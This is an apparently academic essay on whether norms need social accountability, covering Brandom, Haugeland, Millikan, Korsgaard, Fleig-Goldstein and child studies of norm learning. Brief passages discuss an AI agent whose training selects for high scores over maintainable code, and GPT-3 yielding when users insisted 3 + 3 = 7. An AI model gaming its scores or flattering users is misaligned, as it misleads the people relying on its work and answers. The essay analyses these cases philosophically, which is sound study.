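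Brandom's account does require somebody to challenge people, who lose entitlements if they don't respond to appropriate challenges. Ben told Ana about the timetable and listened to her answer. But he would have recorded the same changes in her score if he had overheard her having the conversation with someone else. The score records that she answered the challenge, but not that she owed the answer to the person who made it. Wanderer argues that Brandom's own project requires a relation in which people address each other.

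Reciprocal recognition brings Brandom closer to a relation in which people hold each other accountable, because each person grants the other authority. But two chess players who have never met could each regard the other as a good judge of the game. Neither could hold the other accountable unless one could ask why the other made a move and the other could answer.

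## Why does Haugeland say the learner must care about getting things right?

In "Truth and Rule-Following", the closing essay of his 1998 book *Having Thought*, Haugeland argues that people can discover a mistake they all share only if they have standards for things as well as for each other's conduct, and care whether things meet those standards. Two chess players can question each other's moves and still both overlook a bishop that a sleeve has nudged onto the wrong square.

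### Four elements of a practice

Some rules of chess concern what players do, such as taking turns and not taking moves back. Haugeland distinguishes these regulations from constitutive standards, which determine what can count as a chess piece or move at all. A bishop, for example, moves only diagonally. A coin can replace a lost bishop if the players move it that way, but a carved bishop that slides along rows isn't serving as a bishop.

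Players also need two sorts of skill, which Jackman describes in *Conventionalism, Objectivity and Constitution*. Mundane skills let them recognise the pieces, move them and see that a king is in check. Constitutive skills let them tell whether what they have found meets the standards. Each sort depends on the other, because players can't check whether a bishop has kept to its colour unless they can pick out the bishop, and there would be no bishops to pick out if no standards applied to them.

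The remaining element is a commitment to insist on the standards. However well a player knows the rules, she lacks this commitment if she notices that her bishop has changed colour but shrugs and plays on.

Haugeland thinks experimental science has the same structure. Suppose a chemist seals some chemicals in a flask, weighs it, lets them react and weighs it again.

| Element | Chess | Weighing the flask |
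|---|---|---|
| Regulations | Players take turns | Chemists record every reading, including unwelcome ones |
| Constitutive standards | A bishop stays on one colour | The mass in a sealed flask doesn't change |
| Skills | Recognising a bishop; seeing that it has changed colour | Reading the balance; seeing that two readings can't both be right |
| Commitment | Refusing to play on until someone explains the change | Refusing to let the mismatch pass |

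### A result that ought to be impossible

A chemist weighs a sealed flask before and after a reaction, and the balance shows 250.00 grams, then 249.93. Plenty of things get lighter, so the readings conflict only if the mass in a sealed flask can't change. Haugeland calls a confrontation like this a test. It takes at least two exercises of mundane skill, here the two weighings, and one of constitutive skill, here seeing that something must be wrong.

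Haugeland uses the same idea to explain mistakes that a person's dispositions can't account for. Jackman illustrates it with someone who takes a distant cow for a deer, then walks closer and sees a cow. Her responses alone can't show that she made a mistake, just as they couldn't for the person who calls a cow a "horse" on a dark night. But she also holds that deer don't turn into cows, so she can't accept both findings. The many good looks she gets from nearby outweigh the one from far away.

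Tests are possible only if a practice rules out things that people would recognise if they happened. The chemist could easily read 249.93 on the display, so she takes a risk when she holds that such a reading can't be right. A horoscope that promises "a week of change" rules out almost nothing, so its writer risks little. In the interview *Intelligence and the ability to take responsibility* (2006), Haugeland told Costas Pagondiotis that scientists' results are credible because scientists take such risks, and that astrologers don't take them.

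The chemist first rechecks her work. She looks for a leak, finds none, and weighs the flask again an hour later. This time the balance shows 250.00. The flask had still been warm at the first weighing, and the air rising around it had lifted it slightly. She has found her mistake and improved a skill, because from now on she will let flasks cool.

If rechecking doesn't help, people may revise the standard. Physicists now hold that a sealed flask loses mass as it gives off heat, though too little for a laboratory balance to detect. Sometimes people give up the whole practice. Many eighteenth-century chemists explained burning as the release of a substance called phlogiston. But metals get heavier when they burn, so some chemists tried to save the theory by supposing phlogiston had negative weight. By about 1800, most chemists had abandoned the theory.

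If the chemist dropped her standard at the first odd reading, no reading could show that she had made a mistake. Haugeland writes that when people revise their skills so casually, "all 'testing' is a farce". But if she kept the standard whatever happened, she could never find out that it didn't work. In the interview, he describes a responsibility that corresponds to each danger. The ordinary one is to resolve conflicts between theory and observation, and someone who "didn't give a damn" about them couldn't be a scientist. The deeper one is to face the possibility of having to give the whole thing up.

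Haugeland says the learner must care because otherwise she won't use her knowledge and skills to discover that something is wrong. A student may read a balance perfectly and be able to recite the law of conservation of mass, yet write down 249.93 and move on because the mismatch with the law doesn't bother her.

### Mistakes that agreement can't reveal

Haugeland sees "a fatal flaw" in any account of objectivity that can't make sense of "everyone being consistently wrong about something". He accepts that a community's agreement settles some matters, such as greetings and dance steps. If everyone in a town started touching elbows when they met, that would be the correct greeting there, and the town as a whole couldn't be wrong about it, although a newcomer could.

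Haugeland objects to treating all norms this way. Suppose everyone in the chemist's laboratory weighs flasks while they are warm. If the correct mass were whatever its members accepted, 249.93 would be correct, and nothing anyone did could reveal a mistake. Brandom also allows that a whole community can be wrong, but Haugeland adds an account of what could lead one of its members to say so.

Many everyday norms are partly set by agreement, as greetings are, and partly answerable to facts, as weighings are. A team of programmers can agree whether to name a variable "total_cost" or "totalCost", but their agreement doesn't determine whether their code is easy to change. If they all admire a tangled style, and then find month after month that changes that should take ten minutes take two days, they have reason to think they were all wrong. But they will find this out only if somebody treats the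 delays as a problem with the style rather than just bad luck.

The complaint rules out one reason for accepting the existence claim, that being correct just is being accepted by others. It doesn't refute the claim itself. Perhaps there would be no norms of chemistry without communities of chemists, even if those communities don't decide what a flask weighs.

### What remains social, and what doesn't

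Haugeland once gave the community a larger role. According to Temple (2017), in *Answering Dreyfus's Challenge*, Haugeland's 1988 essay "The Intentionality All-Stars" sorts theories of how anything can be about anything by the bases of a baseball diamond. Philosophers on first base look for the answer in internal states that we can interpret, such as those of a chess program. Those on second look to an animal's skilful dealings with its surroundings, and those on third look to social norms and practices. Haugeland placed himself on third base with Brandom.

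Haugeland's early explanation of norms started from conformism, the tendency of social animals to act as their neighbours do and to bring others into line. Conformism can produce a standard greeting without anyone stating a rule. By 1998 he no longer thought social norms were enough for objectivity, but he hadn't discarded them. On Temple's reading, constitutive standards build on the social norms that conformism makes possible. A chemist learns how to weigh things from other chemists, using methods that earlier chemists developed. Haugeland's account is therefore compatible with the learning claim, although he doesn't argue that every learner must be corrected by someone else.

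The commitment, however, is each person's own. Haugeland describes a player's commitment to chess as a way of playing in which she insists on the standards or else gives up the game, not as an agreement to obey the rules "on pain of being rejected". If the chemist insisted on the standard only because her colleagues would otherwise disapprove, she would stop once they all ignored the reading of 249.93, and the laboratory would never find its mistake. For a group to discover that it is wrong, somebody must insist on the standard when nobody is holding her to it. This counts against the standing claim, at least for people who have already made such a commitment.

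Helm (2017), in *Truth, Objectivity, and Emotional Caring*, argues that Haugeland never clearly explains the commitment to getting things right, and disputes his claim that it is fundamentally an individual matter. Laboratory work gives Helm's doubt some support. One person may notice an odd reading, another recheck it and a third work out what it means for the theory. If the second person doesn't recheck it, the first may never learn whether she was right to worry. How well the group corrects itself then depends on several people caring about the same thing and relying on each other to care. Haugeland can accept this, provided that each of them would still care if the others stopped. *Rule-governed Practices in the Natural World* draws on both Sellars and Haugeland, and likewise holds both that rules have a social dimension and that following them takes resilience.

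### Can the standards themselves be wrong?

Jackman agrees that people need both kinds of skill but thinks Haugeland protects the standards from criticism. In a test, the chemist's two readings can conflict with each other, but on Haugeland's account neither can conflict with the standard. Haugeland also writes that "to modify or repair the constitutive skills is to change the game itself". On this view, physicists who revised the conservation of mass would have started a new game with different objects rather than corrected a false belief. Jackman calls this picture quasi-conventionalist and compares it to the mathematician Henri Poincaré's view that the axioms of geometry define its basic terms.

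Haugeland thinks a thing must meet certain standards to be the kind of thing it is. This suits chess, because people who let bishops move like rooks have changed the game, but it suits cats less well. Jackman borrows the philosopher Hilary Putnam's example in which all cats turn out to have been robots. If being an animal is part of the standard for cats, Haugeland has to say that there never were any cats. It seems more natural to say that there were cats and that people were wrong about them. Beliefs raise a similar problem, because Haugeland thinks something must be rational to be a belief at all, but almost everyone has some beliefs that contradict each other.

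Haugeland partly answers Jackman by saying that constitutive skills can be repaired, and that repairing them can be a central task in empirical research, unlike in games. A defender could add that rationality is a standard for a person's beliefs taken together, so it tolerates scattered contradictions. Neither reply answers Jackman's main point, that if research is an attempt to find out how things are, its standards can be false, not just unworkable. Jackman seems right, but the point does little to weaken the claim that the learner must care. As Jackman recognises, a chemist who thinks her standards might be false still has to keep them long enough to test anything.

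Kusch also criticises Haugeland's account of objectivity. Kusch's view that a rule gets its content only as people apply it makes it hard to say who decides whether a standard has been met. Suppose a chemist working alone must decide whether a 0.01-gram drop in a reading is a change in mass or just noise in the balance. On Kusch's view, her commitment doesn't constrain this decision, which is like his own decision about whether to go running with a hangover.

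A defender of Haugeland can reply that the chemist's decision also commits her in similar cases. If she dismisses 0.01 grams as noise today, she can't treat it as a discovery tomorrow when it would support a theory she likes. Kusch can answer that she also decides which cases are similar. This is Kripke's puzzle again, and adding more chemists wouldn't solve it. Haugeland doesn't solve it either, because he explains how people whose standards are already definite can find out that they are wrong, but not what makes those standards definite.

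### Computers that "don't give a damn"

Haugeland had connected understanding with caring two decades earlier, in "Understanding Natural Language" (1979). Lemelin (2025), in *Haugeland's understanding*, reconstructs its argument about how much a reader has to bring to a text. To interpret a strange machine's output as a queen move, you have to make sense of its earlier outputs as chess moves too. To understand "I left my raincoat in the bathtub, because it was still wet", you need to know why people put wet coats in bathtubs, because grammar and a dictionary won't tell you that "it" means the coat.

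Some texts also require the reader to keep track of a whole situation. Lancaster University's *The Prospects for AI*, a set of course notes, reproduces one of Haugeland's examples. A man called Khoja looks into a well, sees the moon and throws in a hook to fetch it. The hook catches on a rock, and he pulls until it breaks loose and he falls on his back. From there he sees the moon in the sky and is proud of having put it back. The story never mentions a reflection, so the reader has to work out that the moon was in the sky all along.

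Khoja's story is funny because he is proud of something foolish. In the final step of his argument, Haugeland holds that folly and self-respect can matter only to a reader who cares about herself as a single, lasting individual, and that nobody can read at all without caring in this way. He argued that nothing could matter to the machines of 1979 because they had no personality, and concluded that "the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers don't give a damn".

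The argument depends on the claim that understanding requires caring, which is open to doubt. Someone who has never been jealous can follow a play about a jealous husband. Haugeland could accept this, because he requires only that some things matter to the reader, not that she has felt what the characters feel. But he then has to show that a reader to whom nothing matters would miss something in the text, which would be harder if a machine could explain such stories correctly.

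### The raincoat and the language model

Language models now easily handle sentences like the one about the raincoat. Lemelin reports that ChatGPT identified the coat as what was wet and explained why the sentence would be confusing if "it" meant the bathtub. Researchers who used to run the Winograd Schema Challenge, a well-known test of such ambiguities, have conceded that language models have overcome it. Lemelin grants that models appear to satisfy everything Haugeland required of a reader except caring.

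Lemelin nevertheless denies that language models understand what they write. Lemelin defends a transformative view, adapted from the philosopher Matthew Boyle, on which caring changes the ability to interpret texts. On the additive view, which Lemelin rejects, people and models share this ability, and people also care. According to Lemelin, we can't say that people and language models both understand in the way we can say that birds and aeroplanes both fly, but differently.

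Lemelin's example is a biologist who studies how cells divide. Her observations matter to her partly because being a good biologist is part of who she is. If an experiment doesn't replicate, she questions it, and she is also prepared to question the framework of her field. According to Lemelin, this readiness allows the biologist to encounter cells as things she could be right or wrong about. A model that doesn't care about getting things right has no such relation to cells, no matter how accurately it writes about them.

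This argument protects Haugeland's conclusion from the success of language models, but it leaves little that could count as evidence either way. We judge whether the biologist cares by what she does when an experiment fails. If nothing a model did could show that it understood, it is hard to see what could show that it cared. Lemelin mostly assumes that the models don't care and doesn't propose a way to test this.

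Haugeland gave his own reason in the 2006 interview. He said that people can refuse to follow a rule, but a computer can't refuse to execute whatever program has the highest priority. He thought it "absurd, and even vile" to suggest that someone who refuses on grounds of conscience is only obeying a higher-priority rule. Yet earlier in the interview he rejected a similar argument by John Searle, who had imagined himself following English instructions for answering questions in Chinese and pointed out that he wouldn't understand any Chinese. Haugeland replied that nobody had expected the part that follows the instructions to understand Chinese, only the system as a whole. The same reply works against his own argument, because it doesn't follow from a processor's inability to refuse its program that the whole system can't refuse to do what someone tells it.

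### Does caring need feeling?

Helm connects Haugeland's commitment with emotional caring. But a bored technician could feel no unease at reading 249.93 and no relief at reading 250.00, and would still discover the same mistake as the chemist by refusing to sign off the result until someone had explained it. *AI's Indifferent Intelligence*, a July 2026 post by a philosophy teacher at the University of California, Berkeley, treats care as more than affection. It describes caring as being involved in the world in such a way that some things matter and others are trivial, and raises the question of whether anything without a vulnerable and finite body could care in this sense.

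Perhaps, then, the learner needs to have something at stake. In a later essay that Lemelin quotes, Haugeland asks who you are, professionally, if your specialty dies. He means the collapse of a way of working and living, so the learner may not need a vulnerable body. But having something at stake isn't enough. A chemist who will lose her job unless she confirms her employer's theory has a great deal at stake, and that gives her a reason to ignore a reading that doesn't fit the theory.

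A third possibility is that caring is only a pattern of persistence and self-correction. Simple versions of this pattern are easy to build, but they don't seem to amount to caring. Accounting software may prevent users from closing the month's books until debits equal credits, and nobody thinks it cares about the accounts. Haugeland can explain that the software lacks the ability to investigate why the same discrepancy keeps appearing, improve its way of checking, or conclude after enough failures that this way of keeping accounts should be abandoned.

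But something that did all of this, even when everyone around it was content to ignore the discrepancy, could uncover mistakes that a whole community shared. Haugeland wanted commitment to explain that ability in "Truth and Rule-Following". He would need a further argument to show that it also requires feelings or a life that could go badly. In people, this pattern of behavior usually comes with both feelings and something at stake, so human examples alone can't show which of these is necessary. Whether any trained model displays the full pattern is a separate, empirical question.

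The difference between caring and not caring may not show until the learner gets a result that should be impossible. Suppose the junior programmer accidentally deletes the body of a function, runs the tests, and they all pass. She has no reason to look further if she only wants the tests to pass, but if she cares whether the code works, the result should alarm her, because tests that pass without the function can't have been testing it.

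## Can there be norms without anyone holding anyone to account?

Haugeland's chemist insists on her standard even when nobody is holding her to it, but she learned to weigh things from other chemists. Some philosophers think there can be norms where nobody has ever held anyone to account. Ruth Millikan and Fred Dretske derive norms from function, or what a thing is for. Christine Korsgaard and Akeel Bilgrami start from how people govern themselves.

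### What a hoverfly is supposed to do

A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise. Millikan calls pumping the heart's proper function, because the pumping done by earlier hearts explains why animals still have hearts today. The noise doesn't explain this, so a silent heart that pumped well would still perform its proper function.

Millikan (1990), in *Truth Rules, Hoverflies, and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox*, uses this idea to answer Kripke's sceptic. A male hoverfly hovers in one spot until a female passes, then flies to the place where their paths will cross. Females are all about the same size and fly at about the same speed, so a simple rule about the image on his retina is enough to guide him. He should turn by the angle of the image from the centre, minus a tenth of its angular velocity, plus or minus 180 degrees. If the image is 60 degrees off centre and moving at 100 degrees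 per second, he should turn 60 − 10 − 180 = −130 degrees, or 130 degrees in the opposite direction. The fly almost certainly doesn't calculate this, but he inherited a nervous system that produces such turns because they brought his ancestors to females.

Suppose no male hoverfly had ever seen an image moving at between 500 and 510 degrees per second. All past successes would then also fit a "quoverfly" rule, which matches the hoverfly rule except that the fly does nothing at those speeds. Millikan replies that the exception does nothing to explain why the ancestors caught females. Similarly, a red fur-lined coat keeps you warm because it is fur-lined, and its being red is no part of the explanation. Even if all normal hoverflies had a blind spot at those speeds, they would be failing to follow the hoverfly rule rather than following the quoverfly rule.

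Millikan admits that this answer assumes a real difference between natural properties and artificially constructed ones, much as Lewis's did. But the answer handles mistakes better than the dispositional theories do, because the standard comes from the fly's ancestry and not from anything the fly would do.

A male blind since birth would stay where he is if a female passed at the angle and speed in the example. He has never made such a turn and has no disposition to make one, so his own behaviour can't supply a standard that he has failed to meet. On Millikan's account he should still have turned 130 degrees, because that is what the mechanism he inherited is for. Millikan's *In Defense of Proper Functions* argues that accounts of function that ignore history go wrong in such cases, where something can't perform its function.

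If a gust of wind happens to turn a sighted male by 130 degrees, he conforms to the rule only by accident. If a healthy male darts after a distant bird, nothing in him has malfunctioned, but the turn has still failed to achieve its purpose.

### Norms an animal learns by itself

Hoverflies inherit their rule, but people learn most of theirs. Millikan's example of a learned rule is a rat that falls ill within a few hours of eating something and then avoids anything that tastes the same. If it ate soap, it now has the purpose of avoiding soap, even if no rat has ever eaten soap before, and even if the soap was harmless and an infection made it ill. The rat inherited a mechanism for avoiding poison, and after this experience the mechanism is supposed to make it avoid soap. If this purpose is a norm, the rat has learned it without correction from anyone, and both the existence claim and the learning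 claim are false.

Millikan thinks that people come to mean addition by "plus" in a similar way, when inherited ways of forming concepts operate on their training in arithmetic. She leaves it to psychologists to say what these inherited ways are. Her answer to how she knows that people don't mean quaddition is that, if they did, "plus" would mean quaddition, and "everyone means plus" would still be true. That is correct, but it doesn't show that evolution and schooling together determine a single function.

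Dretske's account relies on what happens within one animal's life. Stich (1990), in *Building Belief*, explains it with the example of a rat that gets food by pressing a bar when a light is on. Before training, some state in the rat's brain already indicates the light, in the sense that it occurs only when the light is on, but it doesn't make the rat press anything. The food rewards connect this state to pressing because it indicates the light. Dretske concludes that indicating the light has become the state's function. If a fault in the rat's eye later produces the same state in the dark, the state is performing badly the function it acquired in training.

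### One function or several?

The usual example in this debate is a frog that snaps at flies but will also snap at a small dark pellet if someone flicks it past. Natural selection may have favoured the snapping because it catches flies, or because it catches small dark moving things. If nearly all the small dark moving things around the frog's ancestors were flies, both explanations fit the ancestors' successes. But snapping at the pellet is a mistake only if the frog is supposed to catch flies, rather than small dark moving things in general.

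Brandom (2001), in *Modality, Normativity, and Intentionality*, adapts a test from the philosopher Elliott Sober. If a machine lets only small marbles through, and all the small ones happen to be red, it selects for size and not colour, because a small blue marble would get through and a large red one would not. Applied to the frog, the test gives different answers for survival and for the frog's eye. Survival selected for food, since frogs that filled up on pellets would have starved. The eye selects for small, dark, moving things, since a pellet triggers a snap and a motionless fly doesn't.

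Millikan identifies a trait's function by the effects that helped the organism's ancestors survive. Brandom describes some bacteria that contain tiny magnets, which guide them north. Where they live, this also takes them down, away from oxygen that would poison them. A bar magnet held nearby may lead them into toxic water. Dretske remarked that their magnetic sense is then working perfectly well. Millikan holds that it has failed, because its function is to lead them to water with little oxygen.

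*Teleosemantics* applies the same approach to the alarm calls of vervet monkeys. On this account, one call means "leopard" because monkeys that hear it run into the trees, which is the right response to a leopard. By the same reasoning, what the frog's stomach can use matters more than what its eye can detect. That rules out pellets, but it doesn't decide between "catch flies" and "catch food".

Millikan can accept several functions. She says that the male hoverfly has one purpose concerning the image on his retina and another concerning females, and that the first is a means to the second. This description seems fair, but it means that the same performance can be correct by one function and incorrect by another.

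Learning makes the choice harder. Stich points out that the state in the trained rat indicates that the light is on, that a switch is closed, that pressing the bar will bring a pellet of Rat Chow, and that it will bring food. He can't see how to decide which of these the state has the function of indicating. Godfrey-Smith (1992), in *Indication and adaptation*, also concludes that Dretske's attempt to combine reliable correlation with function fails, though he thinks the failure points towards a better theory.

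An AI agent whose training depends on its scores is in much the same position as the rat. By the marble test, its training selects for scoring well. Tangled code that scored well would have shaped the agent just as effectively, while maintainable code that scored poorly would not have. Training therefore selects for maintainability only to the extent that the score reflects it.

The graders may also be selected. If a company drops graders whose agents write code that customers can't maintain, scoring well could be a means to maintainable code, as the hoverfly's turn is a means to catching females. Tangled code that got full marks would then meet the standard the training selected for but fail the one the company used to select the grader. The agent would have a standard beyond its scores, but that standard would depend on people who already care about maintainable code. Experiments would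 be needed to show which of the two standards an agent's behaviour tracks.

### A standard that binds nobody

A defender of the community view can accept all this about hoverflies and still deny that a biological function puts anyone under an obligation. The blind male falls short of a standard, but only in the way Sellars's clock does when it strikes at ten past the hour. Brandom describes believing something as undertaking a responsibility for how things are, and a heart that pumps badly has undertaken no responsibility.

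*How Norms In Technology Ought To Be Interpreted* defends the stronger view that an artefact's function implies something about what it ought to do, so a watch ought to keep time. But when a watch runs slow, its owner takes it to a repairer and doesn't hold the watch to account. The argument from function therefore doesn't refute the standing claim if being bound means having to answer for what you do. If being bound only means that a standard applies to you, the hoverfly is a counterexample.

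David Papineau, who accepts a theory of belief much like Millikan's, also denies that facts about functions imply what anyone ought to do. Papineau and Tanney (1999) debate in *Normativity and Judgement* whether norms of judgement are a problem for naturalism, the view that thought is part of the world that the natural sciences describe. Papineau observes that evolution may have designed his knuckles for hitting people, but it doesn't follow that he ought to hit anyone. Likewise, evolution may have designed beliefs to be true, but it doesn't follow that people ought to believe truths.

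On Papineau's account, you ought to judge carefully when you want the truth or when the truth matters morally. He imagines an elderly man who avoids evidence about his risk of cancer because it would only upset him. In Papineau's view, the man violates no norm if he can do nothing about the risk. Naturalists, like all other philosophers, still have to explain moral value and how wanting one thing can make it true that you ought to do another. But the same puzzles arise about tuning a car to make it go faster, so judgement poses no special problem.

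This gives a solitary person some norms of judgement. A castaway who wants to know whether a mushroom is poisonous ought to look at it closely, whether or not anyone else exists. But Papineau does give the community a role in assertion. On his account, sentences count as assertions partly because speakers accept a rule to say only what is true, and he regards that rule as a social fact.

Julia Tanney replies that beliefs aim at truth whatever the believer wants. A desire for truth can explain why a woman stops visiting her astrologer only if she has come to believe that astrology is unreliable, and that belief can already be right or wrong. Papineau can agree that the belief can be false and still deny that its falsity alone implies anything about what she ought to do. Philosophers who doubt that meaning is normative make the same distinction, and Tanney's example doesn't seem to undermine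 it.

### Laws you make for yourself

Korsgaard, in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), traces obligation to a person's ability to step back from an impulse and ask whether it is a good reason to act. The answer depends on the person's practical identity, Korsgaard's term for a description under which people value themselves, such as being someone's friend or a member of a profession. Suppose a nurse is tempted to skip the last round of her shift, and nobody would find out. If she values herself as a nurse, skipping it would mean failing to be who she takes herself to be. On Korsgaard's view, she is obliged to do the round because skipping it would break a law she has made for herself.

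The community theorist's reply goes back at least to Thomas Hobbes, who wrote in 1651 that "he that is bound to himself only, is not bound", because anyone who can impose an obligation can also cancel it. G. A. Cohen raised this argument against Korsgaard. If the nurse makes the law, she can repeal it at five in the morning, just as Kusch can decide that his rule about running doesn't apply when he is hungover.

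Korsgaard's defenders can say that a law binds until someone repeals it, and that repealing this one means giving up the identity behind it. A nurse who resigns has changed her identity, but one who skips the last round and returns the next evening as if nothing had happened has violated it. This is a good answer to the objection that she can abolish the law at will. It is less convincing if she keeps the law but decides that "looking after patients" never included the last round.

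Brandom's requirement of reciprocal recognition is meant to address this second possibility. The nurse can choose whether to be a nurse, but other nurses and her patients have a say in what the job involves.

This is plausible for nursing, which existed before she took it up, but less plausible for a private resolution. Groups can release themselves too. Two friends who agree to run every morning can both decide to stay in bed, but company still makes a difference because neither can cancel the run alone. Korsgaard doesn't think of the lawgiver as isolated. She draws on Wittgenstein's private language argument to claim that reasons are public, so one person's reasons can obligate another.

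Bilgrami puts more weight on what people do when they fail than on making laws. *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI* (Fleig-Goldstein, 2026) quotes him as saying that a committed person must be prepared to criticise herself, or to accept criticism from someone else, if she doesn't live up to her commitment. She must also be prepared to try to do better. A mere tendency isn't enough, since someone may be likely to become hooked on social media without being committed to scrolling.

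Self-criticism is enough to meet Bilgrami's condition, so it allows for a commitment that nobody else knows about, as does Blackburn's account of people who correct themselves. It requires more than the feeling Ginsborg's child has that 42 comes after 40, because she must also be ready to improve. The community theorist can again object that someone who answers only to herself can always let herself off, but if she did so every time, she wouldn't be prepared to do better and so, by Bilgrami's standard, wouldn't be committed. His condition doesn't explain how anyone first learns to criticise herself, so it leaves the learning claim open.

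### A test for commitment

Readiness for self-criticism is hard to check in a machine, because a language model can produce an apology whether or not it has that readiness. Fleig-Goldstein proposes a test in which the experimenter chooses a goal and then changes the constraints on the system, for example by giving it less memory, less time or misleading information. The system has a "meta-reflective capacity" towards the goal if it changes its strategy when necessary, so that it keeps doing as well as its new constraints allow. For example, a chess program may use the best shortcut for looking five moves ahead. It fails the test if it gets enough computing power to look fifty moves ahead but keeps using that shortcut when it is no longer the best. The test doesn't depend on what a system reports or on finding beliefs inside it.

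Fleig-Goldstein argues that this capacity is both necessary and sufficient for commitment to a norm, and that commitments come in degrees. For example, one vegan might eat meat if she were very hungry and had nothing else, another only if she were starving on a desert island, and a third would rather die. One commitment is stronger than another if the constraints that break it are a proper subset of those that break the other. Some pairs therefore can't be ranked, such as a vegan who gives in only to hunger and one who gives in only to politeness.

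The test can also distinguish a weak will from a rule with an exception. Suppose two people eat meat on the island, but only one thinks it is wrong. If a drug gave them both more self-control, the one who thinks it is wrong might stop, while the other would carry on because his rule allows meat for survival.

Fleig-Goldstein finds a real but limited commitment to norms of reasoning in language models that are now several generations old. GPT-3 would often agree when a user insisted that 3 + 3 = 7, while GPT-4 kept answering 6. Image generators did worse when users asked for a room with no elephant. Some drew an elephant, apologised when the user pointed it out, and drew another.

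The claim that the capacity is necessary faces a dilemma. If commitment required the best possible adjustment to every change, hardly anyone would be committed to anything. A widower who visits his wife's grave every Sunday may fail to work out a new route when his bus is cancelled, and reproach himself all week. Fleig-Goldstein therefore allows bounded commitments, which require adjustment to only some changes, but then almost anything that adapts has one. Fleig-Goldstein accepts that a toaster able to order and fetch its own bread would be committed to toasting, and is willing to say something similar of a stream that flows around a rock.

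These cases count against the claim that the capacity is sufficient. Bilgrami's condition requires something like treating a blocked channel as a mistake, which the stream doesn't do. Fleig-Goldstein says that passing the test logically entails a bounded commitment and isn't just evidence of one. But this holds only if the capacity is sufficient, which is in doubt.

The experimenter's choice of goal also brings back the problem of indeterminacy. GPT-4's answer fits a commitment to arithmetic, but it also fits a commitment to giving the kind of answer that its training rewarded. Fleig-Goldstein can allow both, since on this view a man who recycles only to deceive his neighbours is still committed to recycling as a means. Further changes could separate the two goals. For example, if the neighbours moved away, a man who recycled only to deceive them would have no reason to continue. Each test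 rules out some possibilities, but, as with quaddition, others will still fit all the results so far.

Even on this account, being committed to a norm doesn't settle when someone is to blame for breaking it. A driver who misses a speed-limit sign because another car is overtaking dangerously has an excuse. One who misses it because he is upset about work deserves a ticket, and one who keeps driving drunk should lose his licence. AI systems fail in ways that people don't, so Fleig-Goldstein thinks people will have to decide anew which of the systems' limitations to excuse, but leaves open whether moral facts or only social convention would make those decisions correct. If only convention does, a machine might be committed to a norm without belonging to any community, but only a community could make it blameworthy for breaking that norm.

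## Do children need to be corrected to learn a norm?

Small children are the best test of the claim that learning a norm requires correction. Researchers can show a child something new, never correct her, and see whether she treats it as the right way to act. But they cannot find a child whom nobody has ever corrected.

### A puppet that plays a game wrongly

In 2008, Rakoczy, Warneken and Tomasello taught two- and three-year-olds simple new games. *Developing an understanding of social norms and games* (Brinck, 2014) describes one called "daxing". An adult performed an action and called it daxing, then did something else and treated it as an accident. After the child had tried the game, a puppet said it was going to dax and did the wrong action. Three-year-olds objected with remarks such as "No! It does not go like this!", while two-year-olds tended to say things like "No! Not in this hole!"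 When the puppet did the same thing outside the game, where it wasn't a mistake, the children didn't object in this way.

The protests suggest that the three-year-olds had learned a norm without being penalized. However, the adult had taught them by telling them what daxing was and showing them what a mistake looked like.

### Learning without a lesson

In *Young children attribute normativity to novel actions without pedagogy or normative language*, Schmidt, Rakoczy and Tomasello (2011) tested whether 64 three-year-olds from German daycare centres would treat an action as a norm without being taught it. In one task, an adult put a small block on a foam board and pushed it into a gutter with a suction head, without saying that this was how to do it. The child then got the objects with the words "Now, you can have that". Finally, a puppet got the block into the gutter by lifting the board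 instead.

The adult either called the child by name and made eye contact, or sat at a separate table and ignored her. He also either handled the objects as if he knew them, or looked puzzled and seemed to make up the action on the spot. Each combination had 16 children, and the table shows how many protested at least once in four tasks.

| | Adult addressed the child | Adult ignored the child |
|---|---|---|
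| Adult seemed to know the objects | 15 of 16 | 14 of 16 |
| Adult seemed to be inventing | 9 of 16 | 8 of 16 |

On average, children protested in 2.47 of the four tasks when the adult seemed to know the objects and in 1.13 when he seemed to be inventing. Whether he addressed the children made no difference. Among children who copied him exactly, the rate of protest was still higher with the knowing adult (70 per cent) than with the inventing one (42 per cent). This suggests that children were not simply objecting to anything that differed from what they had just done, although they were more likely to copy a knowing adult exactly.

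In a warm-up before the main tasks, Max tried to draw with the wrong end of a pencil, and if a child didn't step in, an adult asked the child to help him. This may have encouraged the children to correct Max later, which could be why so many protested even when the adult seemed to be inventing. The warm-up can't explain the difference between the groups, because they all had the same one.

In *Young Children See a Single Action and Infer a Social Norm* (2016), Schmidt and others describe three-year-olds who happened to see a stranger take junk out of a rubbish bag and do something pointless with it, such as pushing a damaged snail shell forward with a piece of wood. The children copied the action and protested when someone else used the junk differently. They didn't treat the action as a norm if the stranger had signalled that it was an accident. The researchers call such children "promiscuous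 normativists".

Nobody had penalised these children for handling the shell another way, or told them there was a right way. The learning claim is therefore false if it means that learning each norm requires a separate correction.

However, there was no norm about snail shells for the children to learn. A defender of the learning claim can say that a child who sees norms everywhere needs other people to show her which ones are real. That seems right, but they could show her without correcting her. If she saw ten people each do something different with the shell, she might well stop thinking there was one right way to use it.

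### Copying useless steps

Suppose an adult taps the lid of a box twice with a stick, then opens the box and takes out a toy. Many children will also tap the lid before opening it, even if they can see that the tapping does nothing. Psychologists call this over-imitation. Hoehl, Keupp and colleagues note in *Over-imitation* that adults do it too.

The first explanation for why children copy the useless step was that they misunderstand what makes the box open. In *The Early Ontogeny of Social Norms*, Rakoczy and Schmidt favour the explanation that children often know the step is useless but think it is part of how one does the task. They cite evidence that children leave the step out when the aim is to be efficient, and protest when someone else gets the result without it. Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy (2018) also discuss a social explanation, that children copy exactly to bond with the adult or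 to show that they belong to the same group.

In a 2016 experiment by Keupp and other colleagues, children copied the useless step less often when it meant destroying something valuable than when it meant destroying something worthless. So they weren't copying blindly, and they apparently didn't think the step was necessary to reach the goal. The result is consistent with both the normative and social explanations, since a child might give up either a convention or a chance to bond to avoid destroying something valuable. The protests favour the normative explanation, because a wish to be like the adult doesn't explain why a child would insist that a puppet tap the lid too.

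### What does a protest show?

Heyes (2023), in *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, explains three-year-olds' protests without supposing that they grasp norms. People and other animals like what is familiar and tend to find unexpected events unpleasant. Children have also learned that copying an adult who acts without hesitation often earns approval. When the puppet does something different, the child feels uncomfortable and expects to miss out on a reward, so she tries to restore the familiar action. She says "must" because she has learned that such "pushy words" make others change what they are doing.

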